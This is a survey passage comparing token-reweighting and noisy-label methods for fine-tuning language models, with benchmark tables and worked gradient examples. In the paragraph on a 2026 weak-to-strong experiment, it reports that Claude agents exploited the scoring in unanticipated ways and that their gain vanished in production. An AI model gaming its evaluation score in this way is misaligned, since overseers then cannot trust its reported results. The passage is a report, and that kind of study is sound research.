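Computing the entropy over only the 20 most probable tokens saves memory, and the result correlates at 0.999 with the exact entropy. The gate is near 0 when the model is sure of its next token and 1 when it spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens.

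Two tokens can have the same label probability, 0.05, but different predicted distributions. For the first, the model gives 0.94 to one alternative and 0.01 to another. For the second, it gives 0.05 to each of 20 tokens, including the label.

| Quantity | Rival at 0.94 | Uniform over 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under NLL | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Push under NLL | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Push under α = 1 (DFT) | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
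| EAFT's gate | 0.085 | 1 |
| Push under EAFT | 0.081 | 0.95 |

NLL and DFT depend only on p, so they treat the two tokens identically. Of the three, only EAFT separates disagreement from ignorance.

DFT shrinks the gradient on a conflicting token more than EAFT does whenever the label's probability is below about 0.12, even if a single rival token has all the remaining probability. This counts against the warning by Diao and colleagues, who proposed EAFT, that weights based on probability alone risk amplifying the gradients of confident conflicts. Unlike DFT, EAFT keeps the full gradient on tokens where the model has no settled answer.

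The gate can be low even when the model is unsure, because entropy is also limited by the number of plausible answers. A model that is completely undecided between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of ln 2, so its gate is only 0.23. For a model undecided between the letters A to D, the gate is 0.46. EAFT is therefore likely to reduce the weight of most of the labels that matter when fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions.

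### How much the model already knows

Li and colleagues compared NLL with α = 1 in mathematics, medicine and the keyboard-character puzzles. They trained for one epoch on 67,000 mathematics problems, 23,000 medical questions or 40,000 puzzles. Before this training, the probability the models gave to the answers ranged from high in some domains to very low in others. The figures are average percentage accuracies over five mathematics tests and ten medical tests.

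| Subject and base model | Untuned | NLL | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, LLaMA 3B | 19.48 | 37.99 | 36.29 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.59 | 35.13 | 35.02 |
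| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |

In mathematics, α = 1 scored 4 to 16 points higher than NLL. Dropping tokens with a probability under 0.2 and using NLL on the rest worked about as well, reaching 38.16 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on selected portions of the tokens in its training data and traced most of NLL's poor performance to the least probable tenth. Training on only the most probable tenth gave the best results, which suggests that these models had little to learn from the solutions except how to use what they already knew.

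The result reversed on the puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 per cent of them after training with NLL and none with α = 1. The other three models solved around 1 per cent with NLL and none with α = 1. Partial credit also fell with α = 1. Qwen2.5-7B's string similarity score, out of 100, dropped from 44.9 before training to 10.2 after. When a model gives a label a probability of 0.01, DFT's gradient is a hundred times smaller than NLL's, so the model learns almost nothing from the labels it most needs to learn.

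Li and colleagues describe the medical results as nearly indistinguishable, which is fair for the averages. But on MedQA and MedMCQA, the two tests closest to factual knowledge, α = 1 tied with NLL once and lost the other seven comparisons by 0.9 to 3.6 points.

Model size also affects the results within a single subject. After general instruction tuning, an automatic judge preferred the α = 1 version to the NLL version 41 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, about 50 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 57 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one. On questions in seven languages with little training text, such as Wolof and Zulu, NLL did better, averaging 16.1 per cent against 11.5 with LLaMA-3.1-8B and 16.2 against 13.3 with Qwen2.5-7B.

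The average probability the model assigns to the label tokens is a quick first check, since computing it takes one run of the model over the data. It can mislead when factual accuracy matters, because most of a long answer is grammar and formatting, and the average can be high even if the model has every name and number wrong. Li and colleagues warn that probability is a poor guide to capability when a model hallucinates confidently.

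### What happened when Diao and colleagues muted the conflicts

Before designing the gate, Diao and colleagues ran a pilot in which they removed the loss from every token in the lowest 15 per cent for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the decline in general ability that ordinary fine-tuning caused. The result fits their view that confident conflicts cause most of the decline, but masking equally improbable tokens with high entropy would better test whether the model's confidence matters or only the token's low probability.

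In a later run on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, masking the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy gave a mathematics average of 65.6 per cent, compared with 68.3 for the untuned model and 69.3 for EAFT. The mask ignored probability, so it removed tokens that the model had predicted correctly as well as those that contradicted its confident predictions. The correctly predicted tokens have hardly any gradient, so the lower score more likely came from losing the contradictory ones, some of which evidently can teach the model something useful.

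In the main experiment, Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-trained models for ten epochs on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. They compared EAFT with ordinary fine-tuning, DFT, the example-weighting method FLOW, and Jiacheng Lin and colleagues' TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting), which weights each token by how difficult it is for the model. The first figure in each cell is the average mathematics score, and the second is the change in the average of three general tests.

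| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.3 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Ordinary | 69.4, −4.6 | 66.5, −3.2 | 40.1, −6.0 |
| FLOW | 69.2, −2.0 | 65.4, −2.4 | 40.4, −5.2 |
| DFT | 63.5, −3.0 | 55.3, −4.1 | 36.4, −8.4 |
| TALR | 64.4, −4.9 | 59.5, −4.9 | 40.0, −5.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3, −1.0 | 65.5, −1.1 | 39.4, −3.9 |

EAFT scored within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics and lost the least general ability on all three models. A one-point difference is small here because two of the three mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, and one more or one fewer correct answer on either changes the average by 1.1 points.

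EAFT preserved factual knowledge less well than it preserved the general average, which combines MMLU with a test of following instructions and a test of what Chinese pronouns refer to. MMLU is the only one of the three that tests factual knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-32B's MMLU score by 7.2 points, and EAFT lowered it by 5.1. For GLM4-9B, the losses were 12.9 and 9.4 points. EAFT therefore prevented less than a third of the MMLU loss in both models. For Qwen3-4B, neither method changed the MMLU score by more than 0.6 points, and most of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning was a 10.7-point drop on the Chinese pronoun test.

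EAFT gave similar results in two other subjects. After training on medical reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 73.7 per cent on medical tests with EAFT and 73.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, while its general average fell by 1.6 points with EAFT and 4.8 with ordinary fine-tuning. When a model was trained to call software tools, its tool-use score rose by 0.3 points with EAFT and 0.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, while its general ability fell by 3.6 points and 6.3 points respectively.

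### Why DFT wins in one study and loses in another

Wu and colleagues found that DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 14 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Diao and colleagues found that it did 11 points worse on Qwen2.5-32B. A coding error is unlikely to explain the difference, because Li, He and colleagues (2026) have since run the methods side by side in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. They trained base models for one epoch on NuminaMath-CoT, the collection of mathematics solutions that Wu and colleagues had used. The figures are average percentages on five mathematics tests.

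| Base model | Untuned | Ordinary | DFT | TALR | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.15 | 15.47 | 32.81 | 28.15 | 14.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.03 | 21.93 | 37.52 | 35.77 | 22.73 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.01 | 20.00 | 34.66 | 33.89 | 19.75 |

DFT and TALR again did far better than ordinary fine-tuning, but EAFT did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The ranking evidently depends on the set-up, and at least three differences between the set-ups could explain this.

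The most important difference is probably in the training solutions. NuminaMath-CoT gathers solutions from many sources, and ordinary fine-tuning on it raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B only from 20.2 to 22.7 per cent in Li and colleagues' main experiment. Most of its improbable tokens seem to reflect style or noise, and DFT gains by ignoring them. Diao and colleagues' solutions came from one strong model and were all correct. Ordinary fine-tuning on them raised Qwen2.5-32B by 22.7 points, so the improbable tokens must have been worth learning, and a method that gives them less weight loses much of the benefit.

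The starting models also differ. Wu and colleagues used base models and drew test answers at a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's raw probabilities. At that temperature, a model with more concentrated probabilities makes fewer random errors, even if its mathematical ability is no greater. Diao and colleagues started from instruction-trained models, whose probabilities are already fairly concentrated, so there was less to gain from DFT's sharpening.

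The length of training also differs, one epoch against ten. Wu and colleagues found that DFT raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, so more tokens end up with very high or very low probabilities. As a token's probability falls, its weight shrinks further, and this continues for much longer over ten epochs than over one.

None of the three studies changed these conditions one at a time. Results on code do help with one point, since two of the groups trained on the same collection, Magicoder-OSS. With α = 1, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in programming, averaged 77.8 per cent against 74.7 with NLL. DFT lowered the average of Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.7 to 40.0 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 43.2 to 42.2. With the data held roughly constant, trusting the model paid off for the one that already knew the subject. (The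 smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, doesn't fit the pattern. It gained 2.6 points.)

### Favouring the tokens in the middle

DFT gives its largest weights to tokens that the model already predicts well, which seems wasteful. Two methods from 2026 reduce the weight of tokens to which the model assigns either very high or very low probability.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, asked which weights would bring a model closest to an expert's behaviour if its output could move only a fixed distance from where it started. The ideal rule compares the expert's probability for a token, p*, with the model's own. In the form that DFT's weight takes when multiplied by a correction, it is

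$$w = p\left[\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

A token that the expert uses often and the model uses rarely should get a large positive weight. If the model uses a token more often than the expert would, the weight is negative, even though the token appeared in the training answer. Since nobody knows p* for each token, Sabbaghi and colleagues replace it with a constant, 0.93, close to the average probability that models give to the tokens of their own correct answers. They also set negative weights to zero, because otherwise training would make ordinary words such as "is" and "of" less likely.

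With the constant, the weight is largest at a probability of about 0.55 and is zero above 0.93. At p = 0.05 it is 0.28, compared with 0.05 for DFT, so the model learns more from surprising tokens with InfoSFT. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that InfoSFT gives better results on mathematics and code than ordinary fine-tuning or DFT, and that the model loses less of its earlier abilities for a given gain on a new task. However, the constant also removes the part of the rule that could have identified a bad label. In the worked example, the rule gives exactly the same weight to the case where the model disagrees with the label and the case where it doesn't know the answer.

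TrimSFT, the method of Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, does distinguish them, without using entropy. It works from the logit gap Δ, the label's logit minus that of its strongest rival:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta - 1.5)^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}\right)$$

The weight peaks when the label is about 4.5 times as probable as its nearest rival. In the example with a rival at 0.94, the gap is −2.9 and the weight is about 2 in 10 million, so TrimSFT suppresses a label that conflicts with a confident prediction much more completely than EAFT does. With 20 equally probable tokens, the gap is 0 and the weight is 0.17, so an uncertain token keeps about a sixth of its normal influence.

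Jia and colleagues trained six base models on 20,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, and TrimSFT had the best average on five of them. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 15.5 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 29.3 with DFT and 31.8 with TrimSFT. Trimming only the easy tokens gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, and trimming only the hard ones did worse on the hardest problems. Improbable tokens were harmful, at least on this dataset. Focal loss, which gives them extra weight, cut the same model's average to 3.3 per cent, from 14.6 before fine-tuning.

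### Muting a wrong label without reversing it

In practice, these methods use only zero or positive weights. Li, He and colleagues show that such a weight only scales how strongly the NLL pushes up the label's logit. A positive weight raises the logit and a zero weight removes the token's direct effect, so no weight these methods use makes the label less probable.

Suppose the label is wrongly "Belmopan", and the model gives Punta Gorda 0.94 and Belmopan 0.05. EAFT's gate shrinks the update towards Belmopan to about a twelfth of its unweighted size, but every epoch still moves the model towards the wrong answer. A weight of 0 would be enough to protect a model that is already right, but it can't undo an error the model has learned from other examples. The proof also concerns only the token's own loss, so training on other tokens may still move the answer in either direction.

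Li, He and colleagues' alternative, SCALE, corrects the model after ordinary fine-tuning. They first train a LoRA adapter on all the labels. Then they freeze it and train a gate λ for each layer and token position:

$$u = Wh + \lambda\,\Delta W h$$

h is the input to a layer, W is the layer's original weights, and ΔW is the update that fine-tuning added. Setting λ to 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, 0 removes the update, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. Training the gates uses no labels and aims only to lower the model's predictive entropy.

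Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.6 per cent on mathematics benchmarks when fine-tuned with SCALE, 6.1 points more than with DFT. Li, He and colleagues chose the best of 42 settings for the range of λ using those same benchmarks, so the real advantage is probably smaller. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, SCALE scored 30.8 per cent, compared with 35.4 for ordinary fine-tuning and 34.4 for the untuned model.

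Lowering entropy is risky for facts. In Li, He and colleagues' analysis of a choice between one right and one wrong answer, it strengthens whatever supports the answer the model already leans towards, even if that answer is wrong. SCALE can reverse what a bad label taught, but it cannot distinguish bad labels from good ones, so it may reverse a correction instead.

### When a confident model is wrong

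Now suppose the label, Punta Gorda, is right, and fine-tuning is supposed to correct a model that gives Belmopan 0.94 and Punta Gorda 0.05. The push towards Punta Gorda is 0.95 under NLL, 0.081 under EAFT and 0.0475 under DFT, the same as if the label were wrong. EAFT's gate value rises a little as Punta Gorda becomes more probable, but with only two likely candidates it never exceeds 0.23. The model can still learn the correction under EAFT or DFT if it sees the example often enough, but much more slowly than under NLL.

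Diao and colleagues say that EAFT is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and that it preserves a model's confident errors. Factual errors may be especially likely to persist. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that low-entropy tokens are often nouns and numbers, and an entropy gate gives these tokens less weight whether the model has them right or wrong.

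Most of the results so far come from mathematics, code and general skills, where a model can improve by making better use of what it knows. In the few factual tests, ordinary fine-tuning did better when the labels were clean. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. On OpenBookQA, Li and colleagues found that NLL beat α = 1 by 95.0 to 93.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-14B and by 91.0 to 86.2 with the 7-billion-parameter version. When they deliberately corrupted some of the labels, α = 1 did much better than NLL.

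Heimann and Jacob (2026) give the most detailed factual comparison in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*. One of their datasets has 1,176 facts about housing law in different places, chosen because Qwen3.5-9B-Base had no confident belief about them. Each training answer was a yes or no with a legal citation and some standard prose. They measured how reliably the model ranked places where the answer is yes above places where it is no, with 0.5 meaning chance. The untuned model scored 0.560, compared with 0.652 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.529 after DFT. DFT doesn't distinguish facts the model doesn't know from facts that contradict its beliefs, and here it failed to teach facts the model didn't know.

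For another dataset, Heimann and Jacob changed the numbers in real eviction laws, for example to a notice period of thirty-seven days, and tested whether models learned the altered values. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1-8B gave the tokens of the altered values an average log-probability of −0.61, equivalent to a probability of about 0.54. After DFT it was −17.4, or less than one in ten million. Resistance to false labels could be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old answer, because DFT also made the true values less likely. Their log-probability fell from −2.7 in the untuned model to −8.6, compared with −5.0 after ordinary fine-tuning.

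Heimann and Jacob divide the loss among tokens by their role, without using the model's confidence. In the housing data, citations took up 81 per cent of the loss weight under ordinary fine-tuning and the answers only 5 per cent. Balancing the roles raised the ranking score to as much as 0.769. Grouping tokens by how probable the model found them worked no better than grouping them at random, and a classifier that used both probability and entropy recovered at most a third of the gain. At least in formulaic text like this, confidence is a poor guide to which tokens contain the fact. Heimann and Jacob did not test EAFT, InfoSFT or TrimSFT.

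They also built a test that anyone choosing between token weights could copy. It contains 246 legal facts that Qwen3.5-9B-Base repeatedly got wrong and 750 that it got right, all with true labels. The test counts both the facts the model newly gets right and those it newly gets wrong. Measuring only forgetting can mislead, because the methods that made the model forget the fewest facts had often corrected very few.

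## When the labels are less reliable than the model

When labels come from hurried crowd workers, keyword rules or a much smaller model, the model may be right more often than the labels, which weakens the earlier argument for trusting the label. Suppose that 70 per cent of the labels are right, the model would answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly, and the two make mistakes independently. The model is then right and the label wrong on 24 per cent of questions, and the reverse on 14 per cent, so a label that contradicts the model is more likely to be a mistake than a fact the model lacks.

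### How often a flag is right

A test can catch most of the wrong labels even when most of the labels it flags are correct. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a test flags 80 per cent of the wrong labels and 10 per cent of the correct ones. It would flag 800 wrong labels and 900 correct ones.

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
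| Not flagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |

Only 800 of the 1,700 flags are right, or 47 per cent. If r is the share of labels that are wrong, t the share of wrong labels the test catches and f the share of correct labels it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f}$$

With the same test, the figure passes 50 per cent when about 11 per cent of the labels are wrong, and rises to 77 per cent when 30 per cent are wrong.

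Removing all 1,700 flagged examples would cut the error rate from 10 to 2.4 per cent, but it would also discard 900 correct labels. Those are probably the correct labels to which the model gives the lowest probability, so they include much of what it could have learned. Replacing the flagged labels with the model's answers would be worse. If a flag means that the model's answer differs from the label, all 900 correct labels would become wrong, and the set would have at least 1,100 wrong labels instead of 1,000. Having people check the flagged examples would find 80 per cent of the errors with 17 per cent of the work of checking everything.

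### Older methods for wrong labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so partway through training a wrongly labelled example often still has a high loss. The simplest method discards the examples with the highest loss at that point.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, sent these examples back to annotators instead. From a budget of 12,000 labels, they used 10,000 to label different examples once, trained a model, and used the remaining 2,000 to get two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 81.6 per cent on detecting offensive language and 59.1 per cent on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Labelling 12,000 examples once gave 81.5 and 58.7 per cent. The gains were tiny, but there was little room for improvement, since even the best available labels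 for all 12,000 examples gave only 82.0 and 59.6 per cent.

High loss is a less reliable sign of error in factual data, because models are also slow to learn true but Unknown facts.

*Confident Learning* (2019) sets a separate threshold for each class of label. A model first predicts the label of every example without having trained on that example. The threshold for class j is the average probability the model gives to j over X_j, the examples labelled j:

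$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

An example with some other label is suspect if its probability for class j exceeds t_j, the average probability of j among examples labelled j. If film reviews labelled positive get an average probability of 0.7 for "positive", a review labelled negative that gets 0.85 for "positive" is suspect. Counting the suspects for each pair of classes shows which classes the annotators tend to confuse.

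The method found label problems in well-known datasets, including ImageNet and Amazon Reviews. However, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the labels the method flagged in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not match the errors that people recognised. The method also needs many examples of each class because it averages over them, and a label such as "Punta Gorda" may belong to only one question in a dataset.

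The bootstrapping loss, from *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014) by Reed and colleagues, keeps every example but trains towards a mixture of the label and the model's current prediction:

$$L = -\sum_k \left[\beta\, t_k + (1-\beta)\, z_k\right] \log q_k$$

Here q_k is the model's probability for answer k, t_k is 1 for the label and 0 otherwise, and β sets how much the label counts. In the "hard" version, z_k is 1 for the model's top answer and 0 for the rest. In the "soft" version, z_k is q_k.

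Suppose the label is wrongly "Belmopan", the model gives Punta Gorda a probability of 0.94 and Belmopan 0.05, and β is 0.8. The hard version pushes Belmopan's logit up by 0.75, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary loss. If training on this example continues until Belmopan becomes the model's top answer, the target then puts all its weight on the wrong label. With β at 0.4, Belmopan's probability would stop rising at 0.4 and the model would keep its answer, but a correct label couldn't change the model's answer either.

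*L2B* (2022) criticises the loss for using the same β on every example, which can still let the model fit wrong labels or alter correct ones. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the loss scored 81.2 and 59.1 per cent on the two tasks, slightly worse than ordinary training on one and slightly better on the other.

### What a few clean labels are worth

Weak supervision means training on labels from cheap sources such as keyword rules. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined methods designed for such labels, using the small language model RoBERTa on eight English datasets. The tasks included sorting news by topic and finding names in text.

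The methods looked effective in earlier work partly because researchers used a clean validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues used weak labels for validation as well, the trained models barely outperformed the rules that had produced the labels.

They then used the clean examples for training instead of validation. On most of the classification tasks, fine-tuning on 10 to 20 clean examples per class matched or beat COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, which used the same examples only for validation. The hardest name-finding dataset needed 400 clean sentences, equal to only 0.3 per cent of its weakly labelled data.

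The weak labels still helped when clean ones were very scarce. Fine-tuning on all the weak labels and then on the clean ones worked about as well as using more elaborate methods before the same clean training. With 50 clean examples per class (or 500 clean sentences for the name-finding tasks), adding the weak labels improved results by less than 1 per cent on six of the eight datasets.

The most useful clean examples were those that contradicted the rules. Results were best when around 50 per cent of the clean labels agreed with the weak ones, and got much worse above 70 per cent. Someone who can check only a few examples should therefore include some where the weak labels are wrong, which is another reason to check flagged examples first.

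A few clean examples can teach a model what counts as sports news because the same concept applies to every article. They can't teach it thousands of unrelated facts, so for factual data the result is mainly a reason to pay for clean labels before trying a complicated method.

### Detecting and rewriting noisy answers with RobustFT

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, adapted label cleaning to language models. Their method uses the model's own answers in four steps.

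1. The model answers each question directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and reviewing its reasoning.
2. A checker compares both answers with the label. If they agree, the example counts as clean.
3. For every other example, the model answers again with a few similar clean examples in the prompt. A reviewer combines this answer with the reasoned one to make a new label.
4. The method keeps the half of the new labels that the model is most confident about and discards the rest.

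Luo and colleagues corrupted 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the training labels in five datasets. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in per cent on three of them: MMLU, PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) and FPB (the sentiment of financial news). For "self-labels", they replaced every label with the model's own answer, so the result doesn't depend on how many labels were wrong.

| Method | MMLU, 30% wrong | MMLU, 70% | PubMedQA, 30% | PubMedQA, 70% | FPB, 30% | FPB, 70% |
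|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.3 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.5 | 37.3 | 66.4 | 32.8 | 79.7 | 34.9 |
| Self-labels | 64.7 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| RobustFT | 68.2 | 67.6 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 84.4 | 76.2 |

With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse than no fine-tuning on MMLU and PubMedQA. RobustFT improved on the untuned model in every column, although usually by only 2 to 4 points. Ignoring the labels completely worked better on financial sentiment when most of them were wrong. (For the last RobustFT figure, the paper gives 76.2 in one table and 73.2 in another.)

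The checker and the final selection mattered most. On MMLU with 30 per cent noise, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 65.3 without the checker and to 65.7 without the selection, both close to the untuned model's accuracy. Removing the reviewer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. None of these variants discards everything the checker flags, so we can't tell from them how much the rewritten labels add.

Asking the model directly to pick out noisy examples failed. With 70 per cent noise, this gave scores of 44.0 per cent on MMLU and 22.6 per cent on PubMedQA, and the PubMedQA score was lower than the one from training on all the labels. Comparing a label with the model's own answer seems much safer than asking the model whether the label looks right.

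### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an extreme case of unreliable labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They compared the result with the same large model trained on true labels, using the performance gap recovered (PGR):

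$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model scores 60 per cent, and a strong model scores 70 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 per cent when trained on true labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A strong model that copied the weak model perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

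The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The strong models almost always outperformed their supervisors, but how much of the gap they recovered depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest models | Confidence loss, from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
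| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further language-model training on the replies, adding 10 to 20 points |

The confidence loss for the classification tasks is

$$L_{conf} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

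CE is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the probability the strong model gives to "yes", and f_w(x) is the weak model's. The strong model's own answer, f̂_t(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that half of the answers in each batch are 1, which stops the model from giving the same answer to everything. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to its maximum, which was 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

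Burns and colleagues note that this loss is equivalent to training on a mixture of the weak label and the strong model's own answer, as in the bootstrapping loss. Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the weak model gives it 0.3, and α is 0.75. With the strong model's answer rounded to 1, the mixed target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The loss then pushes the "yes" logit down with a gradient of 0.075, compared with 0.6 without the confidence term. The confidence term would weaken the effect of a correct weak label just as much if the strong model were wrong.

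The loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the strong model was not much larger than its supervisor. It also failed to help on some datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. The moving threshold is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the loss can't be applied directly to open-ended factual questions.

Discarding doubtful labels helped even less often. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5 to 20 per cent of examples on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60 per cent accurate, but stopped helping once they reached 70 to 80 per cent.

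A 2026 experiment tested later methods on a smaller pair of models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base on a chat dataset. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of work on four promising methods from earlier research, and a team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic also reports that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the company hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared in production. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the methods would work on other models and data.

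### Why systematic errors are harder than random ones

Random errors partly cancel when many examples cover the same rule. If 11 examples test one yes-or-no rule and each label has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right 92 per cent of the time. But if the supervisor misunderstands the rule, all 11 labels may be wrong in the same way, and a model that fits them well will learn the same mistake.

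Burns and colleagues compared label errors that a model can reproduce with random ones, using science questions and keeping the number of wrong labels the same. They trained simple classifiers on features taken from a language model. In one test, a strong classifier learned from the labels of a weak one that saw only some of its features, so the strong classifier could reproduce the weak one's mistakes exactly. It did little better than the weak classifier. When they flipped labels at random instead, the strong classifier was much more accurate than the labels it had trained on.

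Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by writing the weak model's answer into the prompt. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Imitation is a concern for labels written by people, because language models have been trained extensively to predict what people write. The large models in the main experiments were surprisingly bad at copying the small models' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy human mistakes more easily.

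Random label errors do more harm when each example covers a separate fact. If only one example gives the capital of Toledo District and its label is wrong, no other example can correct it, so the only protection is what the model already believes.

### Labels chosen for mutual consistency

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) ignores the supplied labels and looks for a set of answers that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels D by

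$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without this term, labelling everything "true" could score well. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the labelled set gradually.

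1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable with the labelled examples in its prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, accept it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

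Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
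| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The reference labels for the third task each came from a single human annotator, while the test labels were the majority vote of four. ICM's better result on that task fits the idea that a model can be more reliable than labels from a single annotator. On the other three tasks, its results were within about a point of those from true labels.

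One result seems to contradict the finding that random errors do less harm. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted true labels until they were as accurate as ICM's, and models prompted with the corrupted labels did substantially worse than those prompted with ICM's. Random errors obscure what the task is in a prompt of at most a few hundred examples, which has fewer examples to average them out than a large training set. ICM's mistakes don't obscure it, because the same model was likely to make them anyway. Ren and colleagues' self-labels may have had a similar advantage.

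ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind in harder conditions. In some datasets, another feature, such as political leaning or what people commonly believe, was more prominent than truth. Others had far more labels of one kind than another, or included questions the model couldn't answer. Combining several predictors or adding some labelled easy examples sometimes helped, but not reliably.

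*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that this type of self-improvement succeeds when the model's initial beliefs are a good approximation to the process that generated the data. Making the model's beliefs more consistent can then extend correct beliefs to cases where the model was unsure, but it cannot correct a mistake shared by all its beliefs.

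### Why a shared misconception passes every check

A high-loss filter misses a false label that matches the model's belief, and so does SliCK. RobustFT's checker also counts the label as clean, and RobustFT may then use it as a guide for relabelling similar questions. If someone corrects the label, the same tests flag the correction, and relabelling with a confident model may restore the false label.

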